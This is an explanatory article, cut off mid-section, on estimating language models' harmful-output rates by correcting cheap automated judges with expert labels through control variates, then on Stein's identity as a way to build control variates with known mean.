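# Stein control variates and cheap automated judges in estimating harmful-output rates

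## What is a harmful-output rate, and why is it costly to measure?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers and outside researchers test these models for harmful output, such as working instructions for a crime or encouragement to self-harm, and they usually want to know how often it occurs. The harmful-output rate is the probability that a trusted assessor would call an output harmful, when the output is drawn at random from a stated population of prompts and replies. Published evaluations often report it under another name, such as "attack success rate" when the prompts are hostile, or report the share of harmless replies instead.

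Trusted assessors are usually human experts, who are slow and expensive. An automated judge, most often a second language model with grading instructions, is cheap but makes mistakes. Evaluators therefore tend to have a few trusted verdicts and many less trusted ones. Control variates are a standard statistical tool for this kind of imbalance. A control variate is a quantity that is correlated with the target and has a known mean, so its deviation from that mean in a sample helps estimate the target's own deviation. Stein's identity, named after the statistician Charles Stein, gives a general way to construct quantities with mean zero that can serve as control variates. How much either helps depends on what the evaluator is estimating and where the errors come from.

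### An average over prompts and replies

The same prompt can produce different replies, because a language model picks each successive token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Each prompt x therefore has its own probability of harm, h(x). It might be close to zero for a question about cooking and 30% for a good jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training. Let Y be the reference label, the trusted verdict on one output: 1 for harmful, 0 for harmless. The harmful-output rate θ is the average of h over the population of prompts X:

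θ = P(Y = 1) = E[h(X)]

The definition is incomplete until someone specifies the population. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the share of harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, on which the model did not facilitate the harm. That share was 94.67% for the bare model and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) adds safety guidance. The same model weights therefore have a harmful-output rate of 5.33% or 0.47%, depending on the setting.

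The choice of prompts matters as much. OpenAI built the test set for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A θ of 5% on prompts like these does not mean that one in twenty ordinary conversations produces harmful output. OpenAI also advised against comparing most scores across system cards, because policies, graders and datasets all change between them.

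### Bias, variance and the price of precision

Nobody observes θ directly. An evaluator computes an estimate from a finite sample, and would get a somewhat different number on repeating the whole exercise with fresh prompts and replies. The bias of the method is the gap between the average of those hypothetical repeats and the true θ. The variance is the average squared distance of the repeats from their own average, and its square root, the standard error, puts that spread back into percentage points. Mean squared error combines the two kinds of failure:

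mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose θ is 5% and experts label n outputs, each drawn independently from the population. The share they label harmful is an unbiased estimate of θ, with standard error √(θ(1 − θ)/n). With 500 labels, the standard error is 0.97 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.1% to 6.9%. That is too wide to be much use for telling a model with a 4% rate from one with a 6% rate.

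The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many labels. A standard error of 0.49 percentage points takes 2,000 labels, and 0.24 points takes 8,000. If an expert needs five minutes per output, which is an optimistic assumption for long technical answers, 500 labels take about 42 hours and 2,000 take about 167. The expert spends most of that time reading harmless text, since only about 25 of the first 500 outputs will be harmful.

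Published tests are often smaller than this. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scored its models on nine safety benchmarks, with at most 300 examples from each. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 300 has a standard error of about 1.3 points even when every label is right.

### Which prompts, and which replies

The square-root formula assumes independent outputs, and evaluators break that assumption whenever they take several replies to one prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the resulting errors with the law of total variance: one part comes from which questions happened to be in the test, the other from which answers the model happened to give. For m randomly drawn prompts with k replies each, the variance of the estimated rate is

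Var[h(X)]/m + E[h(X)(1 − h(X))]/(mk)

Extra replies per prompt shrink only the right-hand term. This limitation matters more when the harm is concentrated in a few prompts. For example, if model A gives a harmful reply to any prompt 5% of the time, and model B always gives a harmful reply to 5% of prompts and never to the others, both have θ = 5%. With 500 prompts and one reply to each, the standard error is 0.97 points for either model. With 50 prompts and ten replies to each, which is the same number of outputs to label, it stays at 0.97 for A but rises to 3.1 for B, because B's nine extra replies to each prompt only repeat the result of the first.

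Groups of related questions cause the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller treated benchmark questions as draws from a larger unseen population and found that standard errors that account for such clusters can be more than three times the naive ones. All this applies only when an evaluator wants to generalise beyond the questions in hand. In *New Report* (February 2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguished "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and urged evaluators to specify which they mean. θ, as defined above, is of the generalised kind.

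There are still good reasons to sample one prompt many times. A prompt that elicits harm once in fifty attempts will pass a three-reply test 94% of the time, yet a deployed model may receive it thousands of times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, took 90 prompts from 18 risk categories and collected 100 replies to each from four models, or 9,000 replies per model. The models ran at temperature zero, which is meant to make replies repeatable but does not fully do so in practice. For the open model Gemma 3N E4B, 5.4% of replies were harmful by the narrowest definition. If the 90 prompts were a random draw from a wider population, the standard error on that figure could be anywhere from 0.24 points (harm spread as in model A) to 2.4 points (as in model B). Broadwater found that failure rates varied strongly between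 risk categories, so 0.24 points is probably too low.

### Who did the labelling

No human could comfortably read 9,000 outputs for each of four models, so Broadwater used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Its instructions are typical of current practice. The judge receives the original prompt and the reply, and must return one of five labels with a confidence score and a short reason, in a machine-readable format. The labels are "safe_coherent", "harmful", "non_refusal", "gibberish" and "mixed_gibberish_harmful". "Harmful" includes instructions for illegal activities, dangerous advice and hate speech. If the prompt has harmful intent, a reply counts as safe only if it explicitly refuses, and an academic or ethical discussion without a refusal must be labelled "non_refusal".

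That rule can change the measured rate substantially. If non-refusals count as failures, Gemma's rate rises from 5.4% to 19.5%, while the rate of another open model, GPT-OSS 20B, barely changes, from 1.3% to 1.7%. This approach is attractive because it is cheap. Broadwater estimates that generating and judging 50 replies to each of 225 prompts would cost about $0.95 per model, or less than a hundredth of a cent per output.

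Even with an agreed definition of harm, the wording of the judge's instructions can change the measured harmful-output rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of a judge prompt around one definition and had the same judge model apply all of them to the same replies. The harmful rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rephrasing that a human reader would consider immaterial. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the versions disagree but not which is most accurate.

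In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried several judge models on 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the score. Prompt wording by itself accounted for under 0.5%, which seems to contradict Zhang, but a further 12.4% came from the combination of wording and judge. Rewording may push different judges in different directions, which would make the effect large for any one judge but mostly cancel it across a panel. Adding test items does not reduce this kind of error. Messing calculated that standard errors that ignore it are 53–70% too small in the two applications where he measured them, one of which was the safety benchmark.

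Careful evaluators take several judgments of each output. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) ran three rewordings of one judge prompt on every response, adjudicated the disagreements, and checked a limited sample against one human rater. Agreement between rewordings was 0.747 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper notes that the three versions may share systematic errors, which voting among them would not remove.

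Human experts are a better standard, but an imperfect one. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts independently labelled 270 responses and agreed with a kappa of 0.692. Someone still has to decide what counts as the right answer for each output, by adjudication, majority vote or one person's authority. That decision is the reference label. An estimate of θ is unbiased only relative to the chosen reference label, so an unbiased method will reproduce any blind spot the experts share.

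### A judge that turns 5% into 8.75%

Suppose, then, that the reference labels are settled and the true rate is θ = 5%. An evaluator collects a scored pool of N = 20,000 outputs and runs a judge on all of them. The judge score F is 1 if the judge flags the output and 0 if it passes it. From the pool the evaluator draws n = 500 outputs at random and sends them to experts for reference labels. The judge has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of harmful outputs, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it passes 95% of harmless ones. On average the pool then breaks down like this:

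| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 950 | 18,050 | 19,000 |
| Total | 1,750 | 18,250 | 20,000 |

The judge flags 1,750 outputs in 20,000, or 8.75%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation, here with p for the judge's mean score:

p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

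With these numbers, p = 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.0875. The judge misses 200 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 950 harmless ones. Even a 5% error rate on harmless text produces many false flags, because harmless text is 95% of the pool. The judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If retraining halved the true rate to 2.5%, the judge's figure would fall only from 8.75% to about 6.9%, and a model that never produced anything harmful would still score 5%.

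Lee and colleagues point out that a judge of this type overstates low rates and understates high ones. With these error rates, the bias changes direction at θ = 20%. Real judges err in both directions. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for audio-language models, annotators and a judge each labelled 500 samples. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 that humans considered safe and missed 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe, so it put the unsafe share at 45%, compared with the humans' 37%. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* understated the unsafe share, missing 26 violations, mostly subtle ones, and raising about 10 false alarms in a sample where roughly seven in ten responses were unsafe.

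More judge scores do not help with any of this, because they only make the estimate of p, the judge's rate, more precise. With 200 scores, the standard error is 2.0 points and a typical 95% interval runs from 4.8% to 12.7%, which still contains the true rate of 5%. With all 20,000, the standard error drops to 0.2 points and the interval runs from 8.4% to 9.1%, far above the true rate.

The judge's scores give a poor estimate of θ in terms of mean squared error. Their variance is tiny, but their bias is 3.75 points, so 34 randomly chosen reference labels alone would give an equally accurate estimate. The 500 labels in the example have about one-fifteenth the mean squared error of the 20,000 scores. The scores are still informative about individual outputs, since 46% of the outputs that the judge flags are harmful, compared with 1.1% of those it passes.

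## How can a biased judge lower variance without biasing the estimate?

The judge's flag rate is a poor estimate of θ, but it can reveal whether the labelled sample is typical. Suppose the experts find 29 harmful outputs among their 500, or 5.8%. The judge flagged 52 of the same 500, or 10.4%, although it flags only 8.75% of outputs in general. The sample therefore happens to contain more flagged outputs than usual. Flagged outputs are much more likely to be harmful than the rest, so 5.8% is probably too high. The control-variate estimator lowers it in proportion to the surplus:

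estimate = Ȳ − β(F̄ − p)

Here Ȳ is the share of the labelled sample that the experts called harmful, F̄ is the share of the same outputs that the judge flagged, and p is the judge's mean score over the whole population. The coefficient β determines how much of the surplus to subtract. Its best value for this judge is 0.446, so the correction is 0.446 × 1.65 = 0.74 points and the estimate falls to 5.06%.

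For now, assume that the evaluator knows p exactly. In practice p comes from the scored pool, which adds some uncertainty of its own.

### Why the judge's bias cancels

The labelled outputs are a random draw from the population, so on average Ȳ equals θ and F̄ equals p. For any β that the evaluator fixes before seeing the labels,

E[Ȳ − β(F̄ − p)] = θ − β(p − p) = θ

This argument does not depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge overstates harm, it raises both F̄ and p, and the subtraction removes the error. The estimate would still be unbiased, though possibly noisier, if the judge flagged outputs at random, or if it flagged every refusal and passed all bomb-making instructions.

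When β = 1, the estimator is p + mean(Y − F), the judge's mean score plus the average difference between the experts' labels and the judge's scores. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proves in one line that this estimator is unbiased, because the expected prediction plus its expected error equals the expected outcome.

The proof requires F̄ and p to describe the same judge on the same population. If the evaluator rewords the judge's instructions after scoring the pool, and the new wording raises the judge's flag rate by two percentage points, the estimate will be off by 2β points, or 0.9 here, and more labels will not reduce that error.

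### The best coefficient

If the labelled outputs are independent, the variance of the estimate is the variance of Y − βF divided by n:

variance = [Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y,F) + β² Var(F)] / n

This is a quadratic in β, and completing the square separates it into two parts:

variance = [(1 − ρ²) Var(Y) + (β − β\*)² Var(F)] / n, where β\* = Cov(Y,F) / Var(F)

The left-hand part does not depend on β. The right-hand part is the penalty for using the wrong coefficient, and it is zero at β = β\*, the slope of a linear regression of Y on F. With this best coefficient, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times the variance with labels alone.

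In the running example, 4% of outputs are both harmful and flagged, so the covariance is 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.0875 = 0.0356. The variance of F is 0.0875 × 0.9125 = 0.0798. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives β\* = 0.446, and ρ² is 0.335. The standard error falls from 0.97 to 0.80 percentage points, and a typical 95% interval narrows from 3.1–6.9% to 3.4–6.6%. Getting the same precision from experts alone would take about 750 labels instead of 500, which is about 21 more hours of reading at five minutes a label.

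With a binary judge, β\* is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful minus the share of passed outputs that are harmful, here 45.7% − 1.1% = 44.6%. Each flag above the expected number in the labelled sample therefore suggests a surplus of 0.446 harmful outputs. In the example above, the sample had 52 flags instead of the expected 43.75, which suggests about 3.7 too many harmful outputs.

Setting β = 1 would subtract a whole harmful output for every surplus flag. In the example, this would overcorrect, lowering the estimate from 5.8% to 4.15%. The estimator is still unbiased, but its variance is 0.0561/n, 18% higher than the 0.0475/n for labels alone, and the standard error rises to 1.06 points. An evaluator would therefore get a more precise estimate by ignoring the 20,000 judge scores than by using them this way.

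Because the variance is quadratic in β, a correction lowers it only if β lies between 0 and 2β\*, so β = 1 helps only when β\* is above one half. For a binary judge, the harmful share among flagged outputs must exceed the harmful share among passed outputs by more than 50 percentage points. Many judges will not meet this condition when harm is uncommon, because false flags outnumber correct ones.

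Small errors in the coefficient β add little variance, though. Any β from 0.35 to 0.55 would leave the variance within 3% of the minimum here. A rough estimate of β is therefore enough, although *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns that estimating it from the same labelled sample can inflate the variance.

### More than one judge

The method extends to several controls. An evaluator might have two judges and a keyword filter, each with a known mean, and subtract a multiple of each one's deviation:

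estimate = Ȳ − β₁(F̄₁ − p₁) − β₂(F̄₂ − p₂) − …

The best coefficients come from a linear regression of Y on all the controls together. The remaining variance is 1 − R² times the original variance, where R² is the share of the variance in Y that this regression explains. With a single control, R² equals ρ².

A second judge is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Suppose it has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first. If the two judges' errors are independent given the true label, R² rises from 0.335 to 0.50 and the standard error falls to 0.69 points. If the judges' scores instead have a correlation of 0.8, R² reaches only 0.37 and the standard error is 0.77 points. Two models with similar training, or two wordings of one judge prompt, could easily be closer to the second case.

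A more elaborate function of a single binary score F is no better than a linear one, because F takes only two values and any function of it is therefore linear. A probability or ten-point rating from the judge may contain more information, which the evaluator loses by converting it to a yes or no.

### What makes a judge useful

For binary labels, ρ² follows from the judge's error rates. The covariance is θ × sensitivity − θp. Substituting the expression for p from the previous section turns this into θ(1 − θ)(sensitivity + specificity − 1), and so

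ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (p(1 − p))

Machine-learning researchers call ρ in this setting the Matthews correlation coefficient, a common score for classifiers. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) derives an equivalent expression from the counts of correct and incorrect decisions.

When harm is rare and the judge seldom flags harmless text, the formula has a simple approximation. Both 1 − θ and 1 − p are then close to 1, and sensitivity + specificity − 1 is close to the sensitivity. What remains is θ × sensitivity² / p. Since θ × sensitivity / p is the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity,

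ρ² ≈ precision × recall

Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proved that the two become equal in the limit where the number of correctly passed items grows indefinitely and the other three counts stay fixed. A 2026 revision added a proof in the proof-checking language Lean and credited ecologists with noticing the relationship earlier. Ecologists measure how often two species occur together, and they did not want the result to depend on how many sites with neither species the survey had included.

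The table applies both formulas to the running example and then to two improved judges. Every case has a true rate of 5% and uses 500 labels.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Precision × recall | Exact ρ² | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 80% | 95% | 46% | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| No missed harm | 100% | 95% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| One-fifth of the false flags | 80% | 99% | 81% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

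Removing most false flags lowers variance more than finding every harmful output does. A developer choosing a judge for this purpose might therefore prefer stricter flagging criteria than one building a filter to protect users, where a missed harm may be much worse than a false alarm.

Raw agreement with experts is a bad guide to a judge's value. The judge in the running example agrees with the experts on 94.25% of outputs. A judge that passed every output would agree on 95%, but its score would never vary, so it could not reduce the estimate's variance.

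Precision times recall slightly overestimates ρ² in all three rows, and the error does not disappear just because harm gets rarer. If the judge keeps flagging 5% of harmless outputs, the product stays about 8% too high however small θ becomes. The error is larger when harm is common. For the SARSteer judge, tested where 37% of samples were unsafe, precision times recall is 0.80, while the exact ρ² is 0.68.

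### One formula with several names

Researchers in several fields use this estimator, with different names for it and different sources for the cheap quantity.

| Field | Name | Cheap quantity F | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Control variates | Another result of the same simulation, with a known mean | β\* |
| Survey sampling | Difference estimator | A model's prediction for each member of the population | 1 |
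| Survey sampling | Generalised regression estimator | The same | Regression slope |
| A/B testing | CUPED | The same user's behaviour before the experiment | Regression slope |
| Language evaluation | Control variates | An automatic quality metric | Estimate of β\* |
| Machine learning | Prediction-powered inference | A model's prediction | 1 |
| Machine learning | PPI++ | The same | Estimate of β\* |

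Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, showed that several standard estimators from those two fields that are not in the table also work by cancelling part of the randomness in a simpler estimate, and can be written as control-variate estimators.

The difference estimator in survey sampling dates from the 1970s. A statistical office might have predicted incomes for everyone on a register but true incomes for only a small sample. It can estimate mean income by taking the mean prediction for the whole register and adding the sample's mean prediction error (true minus predicted income). In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) showed that this formula is algebraically identical to the one used in machine learning for prediction-powered inference (PPI), whether the coefficient on the predictions is 1 or tuned.

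Survey statisticians usually treat the population as a fixed list, so the only randomness comes from choosing whom to sample. If an evaluator only wants to know how many of 20,000 particular outputs are harmful, and the judge has scored them all, p is known exactly. It becomes an estimate when the target is the wider population those outputs came from.

Mozer argues that the survey literature offers more than the formula, including a theory of which items to label. Neyman's 1934 allocation rule assigns more labels to the groups in which prediction errors vary most. Survey statisticians also routinely make separate estimates for separate groups. Mozer shows that this matters in a randomised trial, because a single correction computed from labels pooled across the treatment and control groups leaves a bias equal to the difference between the groups' average prediction errors. The same bias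 arises when comparing two language models. If a judge overstates model A's harmful-output rate by 4 points and model B's by 1 point, a pooled correction leaves the estimated difference between them off by 3 points, no matter how many labels the evaluator buys.

In A/B testing, technology companies compare two versions of a product by assigning users to them at random. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, used each user's behaviour before the experiment as a control variate. The company already has this data, and the change under test cannot have affected it. On the search engine Bing, the method cut variance by about 50% (ρ² in the formula was about 0.5), so an experiment needed about half as many users. The method, known as CUPED, spread widely, and Deng, Hagar and colleagues (2023), in *From Augmentation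 to Decomposition*, observed that many practitioners now think of it as a regression adjustment.

Companies that run A/B tests use this method at scale, but they differ on whether to estimate one coefficient β for both groups of users or one for each. *Bridging Control Variates and Regression Adjustment in A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and Qin, 2025) reports that Booking and Statsig use a shared coefficient, while Meta and Microsoft use separate ones. It proves that, in large samples, separate coefficients never give a larger estimated variance than a shared one, and ByteDance has adopted them on its platform. An evaluator comparing two language models has the same choice, and separate coefficients seem a sensible default there too if each model has enough labels.

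*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied control variates to the evaluation of machine-written summaries and answers. It combined crowdworkers' ratings with cheap automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text. ROUGE ranked whole systems much as humans did, but for one question-answering system its correlation with human judgment of individual answers was only 0.31. The variance reduction depends on the correlation between individual scores, so a metric like this can remove at most a tenth of the variance, however well it ranks systems. The method saved only 7–13% of labelling costs.

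They also separated out the noise in human judgment. Let γ be the variance between different people's ratings of the same output, divided by the variance between outputs in their average human rating. If ρ now means the correlation between the metric and that average rating, the labelling requirement falls by a factor of

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

For answer correctness, γ was 0.95, so even a metric that perfectly predicted the average human rating would have only halved the number of labels. The same limit applies to harm evaluations that use one expert's verdict as the reference label. If experts often disagree about an output, no judge can predict which verdict a particular expert will give.

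Chaganty and colleagues proved that, given these variances and the correlation, no unbiased estimator using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance. To reduce it further, an evaluator needs extra information or assumptions, a metric that correlates better with human judgment, or less noisy human labels.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its machine-learning name. For a mean, it uses the estimator with β = 1 and calls the correction term the "rectifier". The paper states that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator from survey sampling, though Mozer complains that this literature has not fully acknowledged its debt to that field. Its contribution was a general procedure that treats the predictor as a black box and gives valid confidence intervals for medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients as well as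 means. An evaluator could use it to estimate, for example, how the probability of harm changes with the length of a conversation, while still correcting for the judge's errors.

The original version of prediction-powered inference used a fixed coefficient, so a poor predictor could make the interval wider than labels alone would. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) addressed this by estimating the coefficient from data, which they called power tuning. They also developed faster algorithms for quantities other than means. They wrote that survey methods "do not use machine learning", which is too strong, because *Model-assisted estimation*, a chapter of a survey-sampling textbook, lists machine-learning predictors among the available options.

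One of their simulations shows the value of tuning β. The outcomes had a variance of 1, and the predictions were the true outcomes plus random noise. When the noise was small, tuning made little difference. When the noise had the same variance as the outcomes, the tuned method clearly beat both labels alone and β = 1. According to the formula, β = 1 then replaces the variation in the outcomes with an equal amount of prediction noise, so it gains nothing over labels alone, whereas β = 0.5 halves the variance. At the highest noise variance they tested, 4, β = 1 roughly quadruples the variance, while the best coefficient, 0.2, still reduces it by a fifth.

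## How does Stein's identity produce control variates with a known mean?

The correction in the previous section requires the control's mean, p, which is unknown for most useful quantities. Suppose a climate scientist runs a model at random settings to estimate average rainfall. The average temperature in the same runs would probably correlate with rainfall, but its true mean is also unknown. In *Control Variates for MCMC*, South and Sutton (2024) describe this as a historical barrier to using control variates with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC is a standard family of methods for sampling from a complicated probability distribution, in which each sample is a random step from the last.

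Stein's identity lets a statistician first construct functions that are certain to have mean zero, then look among them for one that correlates with the target. Constructing them requires knowing how the probability density changes from point to point.

Charles Stein introduced the idea in the early 1970s to measure how far a distribution is from the normal distribution. According to *Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics* (Anastasiou, Barp and colleagues, 2021), the idea was mainly a tool of probability theory until about 2015, when researchers in computational statistics and machine learning began using it.

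### The identity and its proof

Let X be a random number with a smooth, positive probability density π, and let φ be any differentiable function. Define a new function:

ψ(x) = φ′(x) + φ(x) × (log π)′(x)

Stein's identity is that E[ψ(X)] = 0, as long as φ(x)π(x) shrinks to zero at both ends of the range. The proof takes one line of calculus. The derivative of log π is π′/π, so multiplying ψ by π gives φ′π + φπ′, which is the derivative of the product φπ. Therefore

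E[ψ(X)] = ∫ ψ(x)π(x) dx = ∫ (φπ)′(x) dx = φπ at the upper end − φπ at the lower end = 0

The identity follows from integration by parts, and it can fail if φπ does not vanish at the ends of the range. For the exponential distribution, with density π(x) = e^(−x) for positive x, choosing φ(x) = 1 gives ψ(x) = −1, whose mean is not zero because φπ equals 1 at the lower end, x = 0. Choosing φ(x) = x makes φπ vanish there, and the resulting function, ψ(x) = 1 − x, has mean zero.

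The identity also works when π is known only up to a constant. In Bayesian statistics, for example, the posterior distribution describes what the data imply about unknown parameters. Its density is q(x)/Z, where q(x) is easy to evaluate and the constant Z makes the total probability equal to one. Finding Z can be as hard as the original problem. But log π = log q − log Z, and the derivative of log Z is zero, so Z drops out of ψ.

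With several variables, φ has one component for each variable, and the same construction becomes

ψ(x) = ∇·φ(x) + φ(x)·∇log π(x)

where ∇log π is the vector of partial derivatives of log π, known as the score, and ∇·φ is the sum of each component's derivative with respect to its own variable. The rule that turns φ into ψ is the Langevin Stein operator. A second-order version starts from a single function g and uses its gradient as φ, which gives Δg + ∇g·∇log π, where Δg is the sum of the second derivatives of g.

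The name comes from the physics of a particle that drifts towards regions of higher density while random noise shakes it. If drift and noise are in the right proportion, the particle's long-run distribution is π. Once its position has that distribution, the average of any function g of the position stops changing. The second-order operator gives the expected rate of change of g at each point, so the mean of that rate under π is zero.

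Many MCMC samplers already compute the score to determine the next step, so these control variates often add almost no computation. They require x to be continuous, however. Text is a sequence of discrete tokens, so it needs a different operator.

### Why a yes-or-no target is difficult

For a standard normal distribution, (log π)′(x) = −x, so choosing φ(x) = x gives the control ψ(x) = 1 − x². Suppose the target is the mean of f(x) = x², which is 1. The plain average of 500 samples has a standard error of 0.063. The best coefficient for the control is −1, and subtracting −1 times the control from f(x) gives x² + (1 − x²) = 1 for every sample, which removes all the variance. For example, if the first draw is 3, the raw value is 9, the control is −8, and the corrected value is 1.

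A harm label is a less convenient target, because it is either 0 or 1. The nearest equivalent here is an indicator function that equals 1 when x exceeds some threshold t and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the probability P of exceeding t. The choices φ(x) = 1 and φ(x) = x provide the controls x and x² − 1, after a change of sign. These two are uncorrelated with each other and have variances 1 and 2, and their covariances with the indicator are π(t) and tπ(t). With the best coefficients they remove this share of the indicator's variance:

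R² = π(t)² (1 + t²/2) / (P(1 − P))

For t = 2, π(t) is 0.0540 and P is 0.0228, so the two controls remove 39% of the variance. For t = 3 they remove only 8%, which lowers the standard error by about 4%. The last column below adds the controls of degree three and four, which come from φ(x) = x² and φ(x) = x³.

| Event | Probability | Removed by x | By x and x² − 1 | By all controls up to degree 4 |
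|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | 50% | 64% | 64% | 74% |
| x > 1.645 | 5% | 22% | 53% | 64% |
| x > 2 | 2.3% | 13% | 39% | 61% |
| x > 3 | 0.13% | 1.5% | 8% | 43% |

A quadratic cannot approximate a sudden jump well. If it rises steeply enough to reach 1 just beyond x = 3, it also varies a lot between −2 and 2, where nearly all the samples lie and the indicator is always 0. Higher-degree polynomials approximate the jump better because they can stay flatter in the middle.

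However, the table assumes that the statistician knows the best coefficients. In practice the statistician has to estimate them from data, and about half of all samples of 500 contain no value above 3. In those samples the indicator is zero at every point, so a regression on any set of controls fits it perfectly with zero coefficients, and the estimate is zero. The example also favors the method, because the event depends on a single known variable and lies entirely on one side of a threshold.

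South and Sutton give the same warning in general terms, that controls do badly when they predict the target poorly, and use indicator functions as their example. They recommend Stein controls for estimating posterior means but not for posterior probabilities.

### Zero-variance controls

Assaraf and Caffarel introduced polynomial controls of this kind in the physics literature in 1999, and Mira and co-authors developed them for statisticians in 2013. The method applies the second-order operator to every polynomial term up to a chosen degree. If sᵢ is the i-th component of the score, the linear term xᵢ produces the control sᵢ, the squared term xᵢ² produces 2 + 2xᵢsᵢ, and the product xᵢxⱼ of two different variables produces xᵢsⱼ + xⱼsᵢ.

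As with several judges, the coefficients usually come from an ordinary linear regression of the target on the controls. Since every control has mean zero, the fitted intercept is the estimate of the target's mean.

These are called "zero-variance" controls because they can reduce the estimate's variance to zero. The estimate is exact if π is normal, the target function is a polynomial of no higher degree than the polynomials the method uses, and there are more samples than coefficients. South and Sutton demonstrate this with 100 MCMC steps on a pair of normal variables with correlation 0.99. The first variable's true mean is 0, and the plain estimate was −0.04. With the two score components as controls, the estimate was 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which differs from 0 only by rounding error.

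This result is more useful than it may appear, because many posterior distributions approach a normal distribution as data accumulate. But most targets are not polynomials, which is why South, Karvonen and colleagues (2021) prefer the term "semi-exact" in *Semi-Exact Control Functionals From Sard's Method*. With a fixed polynomial degree, the controls always leave part of a general target unexplained. They then divide the variance by a constant factor, but the error shrinks no faster with sample size than it would without them.

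Raising the polynomial's degree leaves less variance unexplained, but the number of coefficients soon becomes too large to manage. A problem with 61 variables needs 62 coefficients at degree one, 1,953 at degree two and 41,664 at degree three, counting the intercept.

### Control functionals

Oates, Girolami and Chopin (2016), in *Control Functionals for Monte Carlo Integration*, let the family of controls grow with the sample. They build it from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two points. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A weighted sum of copies of the kernel, one centred at each sampled point, can produce many different smooth curves.

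Such a curve does not generally have a known mean under π. Oates and colleagues therefore apply the Stein operator to the kernel twice, once for each of its arguments. In one dimension, with u for the derivative of log π, the result is the Stein kernel:

k₀(x, x′) = ∂²k/∂x∂x′ + u(x) ∂k/∂x′ + u(x′) ∂k/∂x + u(x)u(x′)k

If the boundary condition holds, k₀ has mean zero as a function of x, whatever the value of x′. For a standard normal distribution and the kernel k = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the formula simplifies to

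k₀(x, x′) = [1 + xx′ − 2(x − x′)²] exp(−(x − x′)²/2)

The copy centred at x′ = 0 is (1 − 2x²)exp(−x²/2). It has a bump in the middle and a trough on each side, which cancel exactly under the normal distribution, so its mean is zero. Any weighted sum of such copies also has mean zero and is therefore a valid control variate.

The next step is to find a constant c and a control ψ, made from these copies, such that c + ψ follows the target closely. Given m sampled points, the method minimises

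(1/m) Σ [f(xⱼ) − c − ψ(xⱼ)]² + λ(c² + ‖ψ‖²)

The sum measures how badly the curve misses the observed values. The other term penalises large constants and complicated curves, and a small positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without one, a family this flexible could pass through every observation and swing wildly in between. Statisticians call this procedure regularised least squares, and here it has an exact solution. Let K be the m × m table of values k₀(xᵢ, xⱼ), **f** the column of observed target values, **1** a column of ones and I the identity matrix. Then

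ĉ = **1**ᵀ(K + λmI)⁻¹**f** / (1 + **1**ᵀ(K + λmI)⁻¹**1**)

and the weights on the copies of the Stein kernel are (K + λmI)⁻¹(**f** − ĉ**1**). Since ψ has mean zero, the mean of the fitted curve is simply ĉ.

South and Sutton simplify the formula by omitting the extra 1 in the denominator and the λ term. The result, **1**ᵀK⁻¹**f** / **1**ᵀK⁻¹**1**, is a weighted average of the observed values, with weights that sum to one. Of all such weights, these make the weighted sample match π most closely, as measured by a discrepancy based on the Stein kernel. Like the judge correction, the method adjusts for an unusual sample. The weights do not depend on f, so a statistician can reuse them for any number of targets.

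### Splitting the sample or using it twice

The fitted curve can serve as a control variate in two ways. One is to fit it on part of the sample and apply it to the rest:

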